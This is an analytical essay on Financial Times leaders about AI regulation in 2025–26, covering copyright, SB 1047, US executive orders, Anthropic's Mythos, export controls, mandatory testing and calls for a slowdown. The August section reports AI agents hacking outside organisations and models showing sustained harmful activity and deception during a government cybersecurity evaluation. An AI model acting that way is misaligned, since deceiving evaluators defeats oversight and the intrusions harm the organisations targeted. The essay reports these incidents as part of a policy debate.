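Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy had reached a similar conclusion about the opt-out. Their *AI, copyright and the UK's creative industries* (2025) warned that the opt-out would especially hurt people starting creative careers, and that unregulated AI would not guarantee growth.

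A column for Onward, a centre-right think tank, disagreed. It argued that a model learns from works without reproducing or replacing them, so training does not conflict with the purpose of copyright, and that Britain's outdated rules threaten its position in AI. The FT answers that the finished product can compete with the people whose work went into it, even if it never copies a sentence. That is persuasive for a news summary that saves someone from opening the article, but much less so for a model that analyses thousands of papers to help design a drug. The leader did not draw this distinction or explain how a British licensing market would deal with models trained in countries where developers need no licence.

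The FT had a financial interest in the policy its leader recommended. A rule requiring permission would make its archive more valuable to AI companies, and it already had an agreement with OpenAI. The leader disclosed that "this newspaper" was among the businesses with licensing deals, but did not name OpenAI or say that the paper stood to gain from the policy.

The government did not settle the question that year. On 18 March 2026 it announced that it needed more evidence on how copyright affects AI and what reform would be worth, according to White's *Copyright maximalism will stifle a research-intensive digital economy* (2026).

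## The leaders on US oversight of frontier models and the 2026 calls for a slowdown

The best-known early attempt to regulate frontier models in the United States was SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have required companies that spent more than $100mn on training a model to adopt basic safety protocols and keep the ability to shut the model down. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, said it matched safety commitments that many companies had already made voluntarily. OpenAI said it could drive businesses out of California, Fortune (2024) reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In his veto message, quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public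 a false sense of security.

The FT published a leader on the veto, and two critical letters quote from it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, quotes the board's view that safety rules would be better "hashed out and enacted at a federal level" (*Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times*, 2024). Omaar, a think-tank researcher, quotes the board's advice that lawmakers "rework and clarify vague rules" (*California Legislators Not Equipped to Rework AI Law*, 2024). The board apparently wanted safety rules that were clearer than California's and preferably came from Congress. But both critics chose phrases they wanted to dispute, and may have left out qualifications.

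The Center for AI Policy replied that the states could not wait because Congress was too absorbed in the election. That was a fair point, and Congress was still largely absent from AI policy in early 2026. Omaar doubted that redrafting would help, because legislators did not know enough about how AI causes harm in practice. But one way for legislators to learn this is to require companies to test their models and report the results.

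On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to disclose details of their internal safety tests, according to Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*. In December 2025 he signed another order that sought to replace restrictive state laws with a "minimally burdensome" national framework, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. Searches of the open web find no FT leader on either order. The board preferred federal rules in 2024, but that doesn't mean it supported the second order, since it had asked for better safety rules and Trump was trying to lighten them.

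### Autonomous weapons

The FT's first leader of 2026 on the dangers of AI was *Iran and the rising perils of AI in warfare*, published on 13 March. The full text is behind the paywall, but the standfirst called for urgent limits on lethal autonomous weapons, which can kill without human control.

Two weeks earlier, the United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran with the help of tools made by Anthropic, according to Duffy's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Anthropic was then disputing its terms of use with the Pentagon. It had refused to waive its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* adds that the government kept using Anthropic's Claude models while it struggled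 to find a replacement.

The dispute supports the board's call for limits, whether or not the leader discussed it. A restriction in a supplier's contract lasts only until the customer finds a more willing supplier, and this customer could also punish the company for insisting on it. The standfirst does not specify who should set the limits. A national law would bind only one country's army, while a treaty would need the agreement of governments that are already developing such weapons.

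### Mythos and self-regulation

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release it to the public. Posner writes in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs* that Anthropic gave access to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and urged them to fix the flaws the model had found. The US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting about the danger to banks.

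*The risks of Mythos are no myth* appeared on 17 April. According to its standfirst, America was "putting too much trust" in the industry's ability to police itself. Two days later, The Irish Times (2026) called self-regulation a dangerous myth in its own leader.

Mythos has been used as a case against self-regulation, even though Anthropic had just held back a valuable product for safety reasons. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* explains that the case was still alarming because no regulator could have demanded the restriction and no government could have stopped a general release. The public was relying on one company's judgement, and the next company to build such a model might judge differently.

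Anthropic had recently shown how competition weakens voluntary promises. In February it softened a policy that guaranteed safety measures before release, explaining that without rules for everyone, developers with "the weakest protections would set the pace". A former head of Biden's national AI office recalled this in the Financial Times guest article *How to close AI's accountability loophole*, published on 28 May. It is stronger evidence for the board's claim than Mythos was, because a company known for caution cited its competitors' behaviour as a reason for promising less.

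The standfirst names no alternative to self-regulation. Posner wanted governments to approve frontier models as they approve drugs. The FT had suggested drug-style approval in 2023, but only for a few critical uses.

### The order on testing frontier models

The board was more specific on 27 May, in *Preventing a "Chernobyl moment" in AI*. Its standfirst said a White House order on testing frontier models would be "a significant first step". Trump had already shelved the order by then, on 21 May according to the guest article of 28 May.

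The shelved order would have created a voluntary system for reporting advanced models before release. Trump said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 2 June he signed a slimmer version that asked companies to submit their models for safety testing 30 days before general release, a period that lobbying had reportedly cut from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Testing was still voluntary, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the testing provisions did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

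Under this order, a company could give officials a model, hear that it was dangerous and release it anyway. It could also decline the test, and a company with doubts about its own model would have the most reason to do so. Early access was still worth having, because officials who know what a model can do have time to warn banks and hospitals and to repair their own systems. The Council on Foreign Relations called the order an important first step, almost the same phrase the FT had used for the version Trump shelved.

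Its legal basis was also fragile. Trump had revoked Biden's order in a day, and a later president could do the same to his. In 2024 the board had argued for enacting federal safety rules, which only Congress can do.

A leader of 5 June, *The ethical dilemmas of AI*, took a broader view. Its standfirst presents the response to AI as a matter of managing uncertainty and doesn't mention testing or the new order. Pope Leo XIV had called for adequate regulation of technology eleven days earlier, but the open text doesn't connect the two.

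### The controls on Anthropic

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, his administration placed two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, which limit the supply of a technology to foreigners. *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not establish which users were American. By some accounts, the company also suspended internal use because some of its employees were foreign.

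*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) cited officials and executives as saying that the Pentagon and other American agencies kept using Anthropic's most advanced models. The European Commission had only recently gained access to them. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called export control "very poorly suited" to the administration's aim because it cut off allied governments just when they needed the models for cyber defence.

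The FT's leader of 16 June, *The White House's capricious controls on Anthropic*, called the American approach opaque in its standfirst and warned that it could hamper AI development. Outsiders could hardly have judged the controls on their merits because, as Hyperdimensional complained, there was no published text to analyse, only conflicting accounts from the company and the government. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) said it was hard to identify a coherent strategy behind the administration's mix of trade restrictions, industrial policy and other measures.

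The controls were also part of a wider pattern of government intervention in AI. A directive on 5 June had required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limited how the government could use their technology. OpenAI then restricted the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request. By July the administration had changed course on Mythos again, and Chatham House called its approach "volatile".

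The June leader may look inconsistent with the two before it. In April the board complained that America trusted companies too much, and in May it supported government testing, but in June it objected when the government intervened. Critics of the controls said they amounted to licensing, which is much stricter than a voluntary test, so one explanation is that the FT wanted oversight only as long as it placed little burden on companies.

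The wording of the June leader suggests a different explanation, since "capricious" and "opaque" are complaints about how officials used their power. A pre-release test can apply to every developer, with published criteria and a chance to fix problems before launch. The June controls singled out one company's models after people had started using them, which customers could not have planned for. The board's 2024 advice to California also fits this reading, since one of its complaints was about vague rules.

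Still, the danger identified in the standfirst is harm to AI development, which strict rules could cause even if they were perfectly clear. The June leader alone is not enough to tell whether the board would have accepted such rules. The board's next known leader on frontier models provides more evidence.

### The August leader on mandatory tests

In August the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published a free Arabic version of an FT leader credited to the editorial board. The Financial Times' *ترويض جموح الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), roughly "Taming unruly AI", calls for mandatory safety tests of the most advanced models before public release. The board therefore did not object to compulsory oversight as such, even though AI companies were asking to be spared strict general regulation. This makes the distinction between clear rules and opaque discretion more convincing but does not prove it, because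 the August leader never mentions the June controls.

The board was responding to a series of incidents. Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had hacked into outside organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute then reported that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity during a cybersecurity evaluation, including an unprecedented level of deception. The board noted that some people in the industry had dismissed earlier incidents as marketing for the models' abilities. This warning, however, came from a government laboratory with nothing to sell. The board also reported that some independent experts thought the test environment was too permissive, which weakens the evidence.

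The Financial Times asked the companies to develop, secure and monitor their systems more carefully, with proper audits and better test environments. It credited the White House with starting to catch up, but noted that the 30-day arrangement was still voluntary. It added that many industry leaders wanted more than that because they understood how much they might owe if one of their models caused a catastrophe.

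Demis Hassabis, who had moved from running Google DeepMind to chairing it, had proposed a standards body for frontier AI that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. It would test models before release for dangers including cyberattacks and biological and nuclear threats. The FT board described the plan with apparent sympathy but did not explicitly endorse it. Industry money would pay for scarce experts, but it could also leave the testers dependent on the companies they test, a danger the FT had warned about in 2023. That risk would depend on whether a company could reduce its payments after a bad result.

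The board also didn't say what should happen when a model fails a mandatory test. Unless officials could block release, the test would produce only information and public pressure, but giving them that power would make it a form of preapproval. If they could decide each case without published criteria, the unpredictability of June would also return. No test finds everything, so a government would still need the power to act quickly against a dangerous model already in use, but the August leader doesn't discuss emergencies. The June controls were a poor version of such a power. A better one would include stated grounds, a time limit and a right of appeal.

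The last part of the leader is about China. The board wanted the United States to take the lead on controls because American companies lead in AI, but thought effective controls would soon need international cooperation, since Chinese open models were catching up. It placed some hope in talks planned for President Xi Jinping's expected visit to Washington in September. The board argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had learned to limit nuclear dangers while competing, and that governments would have to do the same for AI in months rather than years.

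The comparison gives more reason to hope that rivals will cooperate than that anyone can check what they do. Arms inspectors can count missiles and silos, but anyone can copy a published model and leave little for an inspector to find. Large data centres are easier to see, so an agreement on training new models may be more practical than one on models already in circulation.

### The calls for a slowdown

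In its August leader, the board started from the view that frontier models were advancing faster than efforts to keep them safe. Governments can close that gap by speeding up safety work or by slowing down the models. The board asked only for faster safety work, although AI workers had raised the idea of slowing the models less than two weeks earlier.

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, the use of AI systems to build better ones. More than 1,200 had signed by 29 July, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark later put the number at about 1,337 and noted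 that the signatories included chief scientists and company founders.

The letter asked for the means to slow down, such as ways for governments and competitors to confirm that others had slowed too, but it did not yet ask anyone to do so. This partly answers the FT's 2023 complaint that a pause was pointless without clearer rules, because the signatories wanted these means in place first.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September by calling for a coordinated slowdown so that people could better understand the risks. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly supported the idea, according to AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait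 perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford assessments and lawyers that might ruin a small one, and Anthropic would gain from rules that slowed its competitors. But the plan targeted frontier developers, who already spend enormous sums on each model, and a power to block training could stop Anthropic too. Whether the plan protected the largest companies would depend mostly on where lawmakers set the threshold and who wrote the tests.

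The other main objection was that if American laboratories slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the United States could lose its lead and the world would still get the dangerous models, perhaps from less careful developers. Trump had used a version of this argument in May against a mere reporting system. It is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against the coordinated slowdown that Amodei called for or the international effort the employees wanted. In its August leader, the FT instead treated China's progress as a reason to negotiate quickly.

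Searches of the open web find no FT leader on Amodei's calls of September or November, or on the employees' letter, so the board's view of a slowdown in 2026 is unknown. The August leader is consistent with supporting a slowdown or with believing that mandatory tests would be enough.

Two of the FT's columnists did take up the question in September. In a signed column in The Irish Times, *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), Martin Wolf, the FT's chief economics commentator, called slowing innovation the right decision, though a hard one practically and politically. John Thornhill wrote in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could provoke a furious backlash and excessive regulation. The FT had also warned of a backlash in its May 2023 leader.

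The Irish Times (2026) was blunter in its leader of 17 September, headed "time for a pause". In the standfirst, it called for international agreement on regulation and said the industry could not set its own rules. The headline went further than Amodei, who wanted development to continue more slowly. No identified FT leader has called for a pause.

The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* addressed a narrower question, whether the government should block access to powerful models. The magazine opposed this but wanted better regulation, partly because China's free models were catching up. It observed that new rules often follow disasters, as when the panic of 1907 led to the Federal Reserve, and that AI had not yet caused a disaster but might. The FT took a similar position over the summer, when its board criticised the controls on Anthropic and then asked for mandatory tests.
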